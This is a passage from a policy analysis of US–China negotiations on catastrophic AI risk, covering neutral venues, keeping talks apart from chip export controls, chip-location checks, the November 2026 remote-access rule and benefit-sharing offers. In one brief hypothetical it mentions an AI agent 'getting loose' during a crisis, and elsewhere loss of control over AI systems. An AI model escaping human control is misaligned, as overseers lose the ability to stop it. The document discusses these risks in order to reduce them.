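Neutral ground doesn't remove all personal risk either. In December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at Vancouver airport at the United States' request. Switzerland and Singapore also have extradition arrangements with Washington. Before inviting someone from a Chinese company under American sanctions, a host would need a written assurance that police wouldn't arrest that person during the visit. Visas can also be a problem. According to Richardson, African participants in the Geneva Dialogue said that high refusal rates kept their experts away from such meetings.

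Politically neutral hosts are also getting harder to find. Singapore was among the first to sign the Pax Silica declaration. Britain has signed it too, although Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends Britain as a go-between because it talks to both Washington and Beijing. A country that has signed can still provide a venue, but a drafter should hesitate before letting it choose the inspectors, since its access to American chips or models may depend on staying on good terms with Washington.

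### Two powers first, then everyone else

These hosts could divide the work according to their strengths. The United States and China would negotiate a short agreement directly, meeting in each country in turn, and would cite the UN panel for the science. A wider body would then endorse the agreement, and other countries could join it.

Two powers can draft an agreement and then take it to international bodies, as the United States and Russia did in September 2013 when they negotiated a plan in Geneva to destroy Syria's chemical weapons. Within two weeks, the Security Council had endorsed the plan and the international chemical weapons agency had adopted a timetable for inspections. The process was quick because two powers wrote the text and an agency with trained inspectors already existed. AI has no such agency, and the United States and Russia weren't agreeing to be inspected themselves.

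The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less encouraging precedent for a two-country agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967, other countries won some changes, and the General Assembly commended the treaty the next year by 95 votes to 4. China denounced it as a superpower plot and didn't join until 1992. China now makes a similar complaint about "exclusive groups," and a Chinese diplomat who helped write a two-country AI agreement would be accused of joining one with only two members.

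China's conduct suggests that it could tolerate the charge. It agreed to a bilateral dialogue in 2026 while still calling the UN the main channel, and endorsement by a UN body would let it say that the two positions were consistent. Countries left out of the talks have a more serious objection. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Security Council in September 2025 that the world needed a framework to limit the consequences of "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power." He could see an agreement between the two most powerful of those countries as part of the problem.

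The answer depends on whom the agreement binds. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let its drafters keep their weapons while other members promised never to acquire any. If an AI agreement put duties only on the United States and China, other countries would get some protection without giving anything up. They should also get something specific, such as a prompt warning when an American or Chinese system causes an incident that could reach them. On those terms, the two countries could justify drafting an incident channel or a rule on testing before release by themselves. But a worldwide limit on large training runs would bind other countries too, so they would need a real part in drafting it, even though that would take longer.

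Washington might object to a UN endorsement of the agreement. The drafter could ask the General Assembly only to "welcome" the agreement, which would give the UN no authority over it. The agreement could also take effect before the vote, so that the United States and China would not have to wait for the General Assembly, whose president, Annalena Baerbock, said in Geneva that agreement among its 193 members was "almost impossible." If the White House rejected even "welcome," the two countries could instead use a summit declaration like the one they both endorsed in New Delhi, though this would give China less of the UN role it wants.

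Participants in a discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues doubted the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. Work at the UN would still be useful after that. Chatham House suggests that countries could develop shared terms and compatible incident reports without a global regulator. If the United States and China published the format of their own incident warnings, other countries could copy it.

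The second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, would be an early chance to present such a format. Its co-chairs have to seek agreement among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The location is awkward because Chinese researchers outside an official delegation would need American visas to attend.

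## Can catastrophic-risk talks be kept apart from chip export controls?

Negotiators can keep catastrophic-risk talks apart from chip export controls when a proposal concerns what AI systems do, as with testing before release or warnings about incidents. A proposal to limit computing power would bring export controls into the talks, because someone would have to count the chips, and the United States controls much of China's supply. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Xi raised AI safety with Trump on the day a new American chip rule took effect. That is only mildly encouraging, because canceling the meeting would have greatly harmed China.

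### Separate the subjects, trade them, or neither

Singer (2026) argues in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* for limiting talks to extreme risks. Thorbecke wants the talks kept separate from economic competition, and Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic channels that already discuss them. The best argument for separation is that neither country should need concessions to prevent an engineered epidemic or an attack on its banks. A safety measure included in a trade deal may also end when the deal does.

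Both governments would have to keep the talks separate from their other disputes, however. Kimmel recalls that after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change, even though climate change had nothing to do with Taiwan. It could likewise suspend talks on AI accidents over a dispute about tariffs.

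Others might prefer to trade concessions on one subject for concessions on the other. In what Singer calls "chips for safety", the United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Singer opposes the idea, but there is a decent case for it. Separate talks leave the controls in place, so they don't address China's complaint that American policy holds it back, whatever the motives. Easing the controls would give up part of the American advantage, and that is about the only step that might persuade a determined skeptic. The offer will also lose value as Chinese chips improve, so an advocate would want to make it soon.

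The trade has serious drawbacks:

- A chip works for years after delivery, while a government can drop a safety promise overnight. Washington could issue licenses a year at a time, but China would then depend on an annual American decision, much as it does now.
- More compute would help Chinese developers build more capable models. The safety commitments would have to reduce risk by more than the extra capability added to it.
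- If China can sell safety measures, it has a reason to hold back those it would otherwise adopt for its own sake.

China may not want the chips badly enough either, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200s it is allowed to buy.

A third view is that China will not separate the subjects while the controls keep tightening. A Chinese official could reason that joining safety talks is one of the few things Washington wants from Beijing on AI, and that it would be foolish to give that away while the restrictions grow. Xiao comes closest to this position among the Chinese scholars who have written about the talks. She points out that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating China's frontier AI as a strategic threat. According to Singer, the Chinese team in Geneva in 2024 wanted to get the controls lifted.

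China agreed to a dialogue in May 2026 and to an incident channel in September while the chip export controls were still in force, so the controls haven't prevented talks altogether. It is plausible that China will talk while the controls tighten but won't accept a limit that requires it to give up much.

### Why chips keep coming back

Even if both governments agreed never to mention export controls, a proposal to limit large training runs would still raise the subject of chips, because inspectors would need to know where the chips are. Under Plan A, the proposal for a supervised slowdown, countries would declare their compute. Kimmel warns that Beijing may see such a deal as a covert way to contain its rise.

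A compute threshold by itself causes less trouble. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva security institute GCSP, reports that a Chinese standards framework has a separate tier for systems trained with around 10^26 operations. South Korean rules and a bipartisan American draft bill use similar figures. A developer can report how much compute a training run used without revealing where its chips are or who sold them, but difficulties start when the other government wants to check the report.

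One way to check is to verify a chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. The signal can't travel faster than light, so the time it takes limits how far away the chip can be. In optical fiber, each millisecond of the round trip allows for about 100 kilometers of distance. If a server in Singapore gets its answer within five milliseconds, the chip is within roughly 500 kilometers and can't be in Beijing, some 4,500 kilometers away. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because the network may be congested.

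Parties to a risk agreement could use this method to confirm that declared chips are still in declared data centers, and customs officers could use it to find out whether a chip sold to Malaysia has left for China. American lawmakers have mostly had the second use in mind. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster proposed making Nvidia build tracking into its chips to stop smuggling to China, according to Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025).

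China's internet regulator reacted to that idea on July 31, 2025, when it summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's notice, which cited American lawmakers' calls for "tracking and location" features. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) takes this to mean the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill. The notice also claimed that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied its chips had back doors.

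The regulator's worry about tracking was reasonable, even though a politician's wish to track chips in future is poor evidence that the H20 already contained a tracker. No American agency would let a data center run on Chinese chips that reported their position to Beijing, let alone chips that Beijing could switch off. The suspicion has since spread from chips to models. Xiao writes that a Chinese vulnerability database identified what it called a back door in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned the model internally.

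So a drafter who wants location checks has to make them visibly different from customs enforcement.

| Choice | Export enforcement | Risk agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips | American chips sold abroad | All advanced chips in both countries, including Huawei's |
| Who sees the answers | The US government | Both governments, on the same terms |
| What a missing chip leads to | A penalty for the buyer or seller | A question to the country that declared it |
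| Remote shutdown | Useful to the enforcer | Ruled out, and open to inspection by both sides |

The table leaves one problem unsolved, which is that American officials who know where every advanced chip in China is would also know which ones arrived illegally. A promise not to act on that knowledge would be hard to keep through a change of administration. Location checks also don't show who is using a chip or for what. A Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia would pass every check, and so would a forbidden training run in a declared data center. For an early agreement, the benefit of location checks seems too modest to justify the suspicion they would cause.

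### Subjects that don't need chips

Kimmel's 2026 survey gives some idea of what the two governments could still discuss if chips were off the agenda. Seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people from Track II or AI safety work, rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Feasibility meant the chance that government talks would make real progress, given all the ways such talks fail.

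Only nuclear risk and the repair of open-source software passed 50 percent for feasibility among the former officials. The Track II and safety group, which was more optimistic, also thought the topics more urgent. With feasibility and value combined, four topics led:

- the risk that present or near-future models help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
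- risks from non-state actors;
- nuclear risk.

Software repair is missing from the second list, although the former officials considered it one of the two most feasible topics. Presumably, respondents rated it as less valuable than the other four, or the safety group was less confident in it. None of the four leading topics requires counting chips, which makes it easier to keep talks on them apart from export controls.

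The sample was small and hand-picked, so the numbers deserve little weight. With seven people in a group, one person changing a rating from 1 to 5 would move the average by more than half a point. The former officials were all American, and Kimmel doesn't identify any Chinese respondents in the other group. A drafter therefore can't learn from the survey what Beijing would find feasible, which matters at least as much as what the respondents think.

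Xiao's article of September 3, 2026, is a partial substitute. She sorts the agenda by the three types of risk in the International AI Safety Report.

| Type of risk | What Xiao suggests discussing | Where chips could come up |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Infrastructure that AI-enabled cyberattacks should spare, voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities, fraud and deepfakes | Hardly anywhere |
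| Malfunctions of advanced systems | Test methods, testing before release, incident reports, a regular technical working group | In rules that apply above a compute threshold |
| Risks to society | Protection of children, jobs, education | Nowhere |

She considers misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, which matches Kimmel's results. She suspects that risks to society are the easiest subject politically. That may be true, but an agreement on AI in schools would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so it shouldn't take up much of the talks. For emergencies, she would start with a named contact point in each relevant agency and build from there.

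Xiao's agenda doesn't include chips. She asks only that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, and she says this would help but doesn't make it a condition. She is asking for much less than "chips for safety," because every existing control would stay in force.

Even this request could become burdensome if a drafter turned it into a rule. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and planned a fourth meeting for mid-December. A ban on new restrictions for 30 days before each meeting would have covered nearly four months of the year, including almost all of the time from late October to mid-December. Either government could also ask for another meeting whenever it expected a restriction it disliked. A one-week ban with an exception for emergencies would be easier to accept, and it should apply to Chinese export restrictions too.

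### The restrictions of November 16

Ten weeks after Xiao's article appeared, Washington did more or less what she had advised against. On Monday, November 16, the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to American chips, and Trump left for Asia the same day. Controls had applied when a company shipped advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data center elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out the main changes:

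- Suppliers need a license to provide advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a license, with an exception for many American-owned users.
- Data centers that already serve such Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license.

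"Significant" means more than 12 million points on an American scale of chip performance. One H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. Running at 40 percent of their top speed, that many chips would take about five months to complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, and about ten years to complete one of 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers data centers far too small to train a frontier model in any useful time. Officials may have set the limit low to stop companies from splitting a large job across many sites, though the rule already counts the chips in linked data centers together. Either way, a Chinese reader could fairly conclude that the rule restricts much more than the most dangerous systems.

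The wording used for the chip restrictions also makes them harder to keep apart from the talks. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes officials as writing that the restrictions would undermine the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to "train advanced SI models." The SI Dialogue has the same term in its name. Johnson connects the restrictions to growing concern about hacking and the design of biological weapons, both natural subjects for that dialogue.

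The AI talks and the export rule also involved the same people. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent heads the Treasury and leads the AI talks, which he had been promoting six days before the rule came out.

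Beijing answered on November 17. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and said they went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry firmly opposed the rule, asked Washington to return to consultation, and said it would take countermeasures if Washington insisted on "going its own way." Neither ministry threatened the AI dialogue in its published comments.

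The rule took effect on November 19, the same day Trump and Xi met. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a friendly, hour-long meeting. Xi had met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power. The Chinese readout includes Xi's call for coordination on AI safety and his warning to Trump about Taiwan, but nothing about chips.

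This counts against the strict claim that China won't discuss AI risk while the controls tighten. But China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders and had tariff cuts and a trade truce to protect, so Xi would probably have met Trump even if Beijing regarded AI risk and export controls as inseparable. Mentioning AI safety for a sentence or two required no concession from him. A better test would be whether Chinese engineers came the following week to compare testing methods, and neither government has reported such a session.

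China may also respond later, by retaliating through trade or letting the dialogue lapse without announcing it. The 90 days for existing data centers run until mid-February 2027, and the commerce ministry's threat was conditional. Kimmel recounts that during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the US defense secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military didn't connect the call. An incident channel could fail in the same way if an AI agent got loose at the height of a chip dispute.

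The episode also doesn't prove that Washington meant to send Beijing a message. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, following scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. The administration needed to look firm at home. But a Chinese official can't easily see such motives, and the rule has the same effect on Chinese companies whatever the motive.

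Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions connected with Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). His remark weakens the case for calling risk talks and chip controls separate subjects. If Trump was right, American officials had already been trading chip enforcement for good relations, though informally and without getting a safety measure in return.

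### Drafting for separation

A text can't stop either government from linking the two subjects, but it can make linking them harder to justify. Three short provisions would do most of the work:

> This text covers only AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, AI assistance in making biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. No one who decides on export licenses, sanctions or tariffs will lead or staff the working group under this text. Nothing in this text changes any trade measure, including export controls, or implies that either party accepts the other's measures. Neither party will cite information received under this text as grounds for a new trade measure.

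Separate delegations would have avoided the awkwardness of November, when the department in charge of the AI talks also wrote the chip rule. The separation has to be by person rather than by department, because CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. The disadvantage is that a working group of engineers can't commit their governments, as Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng can. The two men could sign the text and leave the regular meetings to the working group, with a standing instruction to keep meeting during trade disputes.

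The first sentence on trade has a good precedent in the Antarctic Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed in 1959. Seven of the twelve claimed parts of the continent, and some claims overlapped. Under Article IV, a country that joins the treaty neither gives up its own claim nor recognizes anyone else's, so rivals could cooperate on science and inspect each other's bases without settling who owned the land. The article also bars new claims while the treaty is in force. The AI clause has no such freeze, because Washington would be very unlikely to promise to stop issuing chip controls. The clause would protect both governments' legal positions, but China could still face a new restriction the day after signing.

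The second sentence on trade would be harder for Washington to accept. Suppose China reports that a company lost control of an AI agent, and the report shows that the agent ran on smuggled chips. Congress would want to know why the administration had promised not to use the information. The simplest solution is to leave hardware out of the reports, since officials trying to stop an agent seldom need to know who sold the chips. They need to know what the agent is doing and which networks it has reached.

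The scope clause leaves out mass persuasion and manipulation, which GCSP lists as a fourth risk that governments recognize. That seems wise, because a Chinese agency could treat political criticism as manipulation and Washington would object. The clause also omits nuclear command, but only because the presidents have already dealt with it and a civilian working group would have little to add. A short list makes it harder for an American agency to claim that the agreement requires a later chip restriction, or for a Chinese agency to demand chips as a condition of carrying out the agreement.

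These provisions would suit a testing rule or an incident channel, but not a ceiling on compute, because a promise to leave export controls alone would let one party decide how close the other could get to the ceiling. Anyone proposing such a ceiling should put the controls on the agenda openly and bring the officials who run them.

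## Would benefit-sharing appeal to a country close to the frontier?

An agreement that leaves the export controls unchanged offers China little beyond the extra safety. The usual added incentive is benefit-sharing, which offers countries access to AI, its profits or its uses in return for joining. But benefit-sharing suits countries that lack a technology, and in late 2026 China's best models were only about four to nine months behind the American ones. China's government was also keeping American chips from Chinese companies that wanted them. Warnings, safety methods and a say in the rules look like better offers, because China could accept them without coming to depend on the United States.

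### The standard bargain

The model for benefit-sharing is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV gave them a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI committed all members to negotiate on disarmament.

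In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed a benefit-sharing arrangement for AI called "Chips for Peace." The United States and its allies, who control most of the supply chain for advanced chips, would regulate their own frontier AI and share its benefits with other countries. They would also keep countries outside the arrangement from undercutting it, mainly by controlling who gets the chips.

A bargain like this works if the other country wants something it can't easily get elsewhere and believes the supplier will deliver. Many countries without a frontier developer might meet those conditions, but China is a bad fit. It didn't make this trade even in the nuclear case. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes any country that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, and China, which had tested one in 1964, joined on those terms in 1992. It kept its arsenal and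 didn't need the offer of reactors to join. A Chinese negotiator who hears "an NPT for AI" will probably expect the same treatment.

### What there is to share

In 2025, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, sorted the options for sharing benefits into money, access to finished models, and resources such as compute. Governments most often promise a fourth option, training people.

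| Form | Example | Can the giver take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Advanced chips, or time on chips in someone else's data center | Rented time at once, delivered chips hardly ever |
| Model access | Use of a model on a company's servers, or a copy of its weights | Server access at once, weights never |
| Money | A share of the profits from AI | Future payments only |
| Training | Courses and fellowships for engineers and officials | Future places only |

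The last column matters most for a risk agreement. If the giver can withdraw a benefit, it can punish cheating, but the recipient then depends on the giver's goodwill. A small country may accept that dependence, but a country that already suspects containment will see a rented data center as one more thing Washington could switch off. The November rule on rented American chips would support that view.

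### How far behind is China?

How close China is to the frontier depends on the test. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July, beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked only two American models above it. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI," according to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

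That was premature, at least for hacking. A week after the release, government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had tested models on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most capable American models completed it six and seven times.

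Estimates for open-weight models in general are a little more favorable to China. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier put them four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report that puts the gap at four months.

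The American lead may have grown again since the summer. ITHome's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that no Chinese model made the top 20 in Arena's overall ranking for November 16–22. The highest-ranked Chinese model was Kimi K3, in 22nd place, seven places above its successor, K3.1 Pro. The ranks exaggerate the difference, because one American company can fill several places with versions of the same model. Google's top model led Kimi K3 by 39 points, which means users would prefer the Google model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Arena also records which answers people prefer, which is a poor guide to what a model can do. For example, Anthropic's newest model had the same score as its much older Opus 4.6.

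China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between Chinese and US AI at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. By late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

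If China would have an equally good model in about eight months anyway, access to today's American model would give it only an eight-month head start. In exchange, China would give up the right to build larger models, and that limit would outlast the head start. The offer would be more attractive if AI began to speed up its own development so much that an eight-month lead became decisive, but the American government would then be least willing to share.

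Even now, American companies would have a reason to refuse to share access to their models. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts think efficiency also explains some of their progress. If the agencies are right, a Chinese laboratory would gain most from model access by using it to build a competing model, which the offer would have to forbid.

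### The chips in Hong Kong

China is weakest in chips. Its large AI supercomputers have about a fifth of the computing power of America's, and its chipmakers have yet to match the H200, an older Nvidia chip. But Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that there had been "a paucity of orders" for H200s from China, AsiaOne reported. He said China was trying to develop its own chips but was "probably many years behind." If China won't buy the chips, it seems unlikely to limit its AI development to get them.

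Deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips were small at first. In July, US Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 chips each, a tenth of what Washington had cleared them to buy. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers grow.

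Two weeks before Bessent spoke, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong (republished by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). If the figure is right, "paucity of orders" is a strange description. Washington had cleared about ten companies, so even at 100,000 chips each, the stockpile would be more than half of everything they could buy. Bessent may have meant new orders, or deliveries to the mainland.

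There are several explanations for why so few chips reached Chinese data centers:

- **Chinese companies don't want them.** This is hard to believe. One person told Reuters that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Prices don't normally triple for a product nobody wants.
- **Beijing won't let them in.** The price fits this explanation, and so does the stockpile. According to Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, analysts thought Beijing was allowing limited purchases to ease a shortage of chips for training while it still aimed for self-sufficiency.
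- **The American terms are unattractive.** The revenue share, the testing in the United States and the fear of back doors could all put buyers off. But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards, so distrust of American hardware can't be the whole explanation.
- **Beijing is holding out for better chips.** This would be a sensible tactic, since Bessent himself calls the H200 second-tier, but there is no direct evidence for it.

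The second explanation has the most support. It also means that people in China would value a chip offer differently. ByteDance would probably be delighted with one, but the officials who would sign a risk agreement have considered a large supply of American chips and decided that the computing power isn't worth the dependence.

They gave up a lot of computing power. If engineers could link 600,000 H200s together, the chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five days at 40 percent of their top speed. The chips alone would need about 420 megawatts. Engineers can't run them in Hong Kong because it lacks the power, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

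More H200s are therefore a weak offer, which weakens the case for "chips for safety." Newer Blackwell chips would be more tempting, but China would depend on them just as much. Chipmaking equipment best matches Beijing's goal, since it would help China make its own chips. It is also probably the last thing Washington would sell, because the controls on AI chips would then soon become ineffective.

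### China as a giver

China already gives AI away on a large scale. Jin and colleagues report that Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models from a single family in 2024. They found that American and Chinese researchers refer to Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, so American scientists benefit too. These models hardly appear in American patents, though Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use them more than they admit.

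This generosity also serves China's interests. Around major American policy events such as new chip controls, Chinese developers copied open-source AI projects to work on them much more often than before, while American developers barely changed their habits. Jin and colleagues think open models became more valuable to people who couldn't count on American ones. The timing supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, since much better Chinese models also became available to copy in those years.

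When WAICO was founded in July, Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years. He also offered AI cooperation centers with regional groups such as the African Union, ASEAN and the Arab League, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). A thousand training places a year is modest when more than 100 countries might want them. But in most of these pledges, China is offering what benefit-sharing plans would have rich countries offer to poorer ones.

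The stronger objection to an American offer of training courses or subsidized model access is that China has little use for most of it. The offer could also offend Chinese officials by treating China like the countries that China itself is helping, though this is a guess, because Washington doesn't seem to have made such an offer.

Chips are different because Beijing wants the restrictions on them lifted. But its 2025 Action Plan treats those restrictions as barriers that other countries should simply remove. If Washington offers chips as a reward for good behavior, Chinese officials may feel they are being asked to make concessions for something the United States should never have taken away.

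### Offers that might still appeal

A good offer would give China something it lacks without making it dependent on the United States. The offer would also have to hold if the balance of power changed. China can easily believe an American promise while it is eight months behind and can retaliate, but it would need that promise most if the United States pulled far ahead.

| Offer | What China gains | What the giver risks | If the giver gets far ahead |
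|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning of incidents and software flaws | Time to protect its networks | A warning could help an attacker | Probably lasts where both use the same software |
| Safety methods | Better tests and safeguards | Some methods also improve models | Published methods remain, new ones may stop |
| A guaranteed share of the gains from far more powerful AI | Insurance against losing the race | A huge transfer to a rival | Nothing forces the winner to pay |
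| Joint provision to third countries | Recognition as a fellow provider | Criticism at home, quarrels over whose models to use | Depends on yearly funding |
| Equal standing in making rules | A veto over rules that would hold it back | Deadlock | Lasts until the leader withdraws |

Early warning of software flaws is the most practical benefit to share. American models can find and exploit flaws that Chinese ones can't. In another part of the British and American test, the best models gained the ability to run any code on the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. Whoever runs such a model learns which systems are vulnerable before anyone else. The American and Chinese governments have already agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, so adding warnings about software flaws to the same channel would be a small step.

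A warning is risky because the recipient could use it to break into any system that hasn't been repaired. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and American officials fear that the reports reach state hackers. The sender could reduce this risk by holding the warning until a repair is ready. For open-source software, it could publish the repair to everyone at once. Even if the United States were far in the lead, it would have a selfish reason to keep sending warnings, because American banks and hospitals run much of the same software as Chinese ones. It would have less reason to report flaws in programs used only in China.

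Safety methods would be useful too. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks when testers told it to. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so techniques that work on Anthropic's servers may do little for a Chinese company that publishes its weights. An exchange would be easier to accept than a gift, and Chinese developers have plenty to contribute on how people misuse models after release.

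#### A share of the winnings

A guaranteed share is the most ambitious offer. Each country would promise now that if it reached far more powerful AI first, it would give the other a fixed part of the gains. The idea resembles the "windfall clause," a 2020 proposal O'Keefe helped write, under which AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any enormous profits.

Suppose the gains are worth 100, the United States has a 70 percent chance of winning, and each country promises to give the other 20 if it wins. The promise lowers the expected American gain from 70 to 62, but it also protects the United States from losing everything. That would be a disaster for either country, and the first 20 points matter much more than the last 20. If we represent this simply, by valuing each outcome at its square root, the American score rises from 7.0 to 7.6 and the Chinese score from 3.0 to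 5.8, so both should sign. The promise also cuts the difference between winning and losing from 100 to 60, which gives both governments less reason to skip safety tests to win.

The result depends on how confident the favorite is. With these numbers, the United States should refuse if it thinks its chance of winning is above about 81 percent. An administration that believes China is "many years behind" in chips may well be that confident.

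Even if both signed, the loser would have no way to collect. Courts can enforce a company's pledge if it is a contract, but no court could make a government with overwhelming power hand over a fifth of its gains. China has already seen an ally break a promise to share powerful technology. In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised it a sample atomic bomb and the technical data to go with it. In June 1959 Moscow backed out in a letter, using its test-ban talks with the United States and Britain as an excuse. China named its first bomb "596" after the month of that letter.

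Setting the money aside in advance would offer limited reassurance. Beijing knows that assets in another country's banks can be frozen, as Western governments did with roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. It would be better to start the payments now. For example, each side could pay a small share of its AI revenue every year, with the share growing as the models improve. Each country would then notice a missed payment while it could still respond. But the loser might need something other than money. A country facing a rival with far more powerful AI would want the means to defend itself, and a winner that had raced to get that AI would be reluctant to share any of it.

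#### Providing and deciding together

Joint provision fits China's view of itself best. The United States and China began jointly training Afghan diplomats in 2012. The program was small and did not stop relations from getting worse, but it was uncontroversial enough to run for years. For AI, the two governments could offer third countries a shared service that finds and repairs flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids. Neither would have to give the other a model or a chip. This would reduce catastrophic risk only a little, though probably more than two rival sets of training courses.

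The United States could give China equal standing in making the rules without giving up any technology. If an agreement required tests above some threshold, both governments would have to approve the threshold and any change to it. That would satisfy Cai's demand for reciprocity, and it is closer to what China got from the nuclear treaty than any offer of chips would be. The obvious drawback is deadlock, since either country could block a stricter rule just when a new danger made one necessary. The agreement would therefore need a default, such as a temporary delay on release while the two sides argue.

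The leading country could still withdraw from an agreement. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Russia could do nothing to stop it. The length of the notice would matter more for AI. If Chinese models are four to nine months behind, a year's notice would give China time to reach the level the United States had when it announced its withdrawal, provided that the limits bound both countries throughout that year.

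## What could Western governments do to show that containment is not the aim?

Western governments could weaken China's suspicion by doing things that a government bent on containment would refuse to do, such as accepting enforceable limits on export controls or regulating their own AI companies first. Saying they don't want to contain China would achieve very little, because a government that did want to would say the same. The steps most likely to persuade the Chinese government are also the hardest to get approved in Washington.

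### Why acts persuade more than statements

Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 70 percent chance that an American proposal on AI is meant to contain China, and the president then says it isn't. If a government would be 90 percent likely to say this whether or not it was true, the statement gives the officials no reason to change their estimate.

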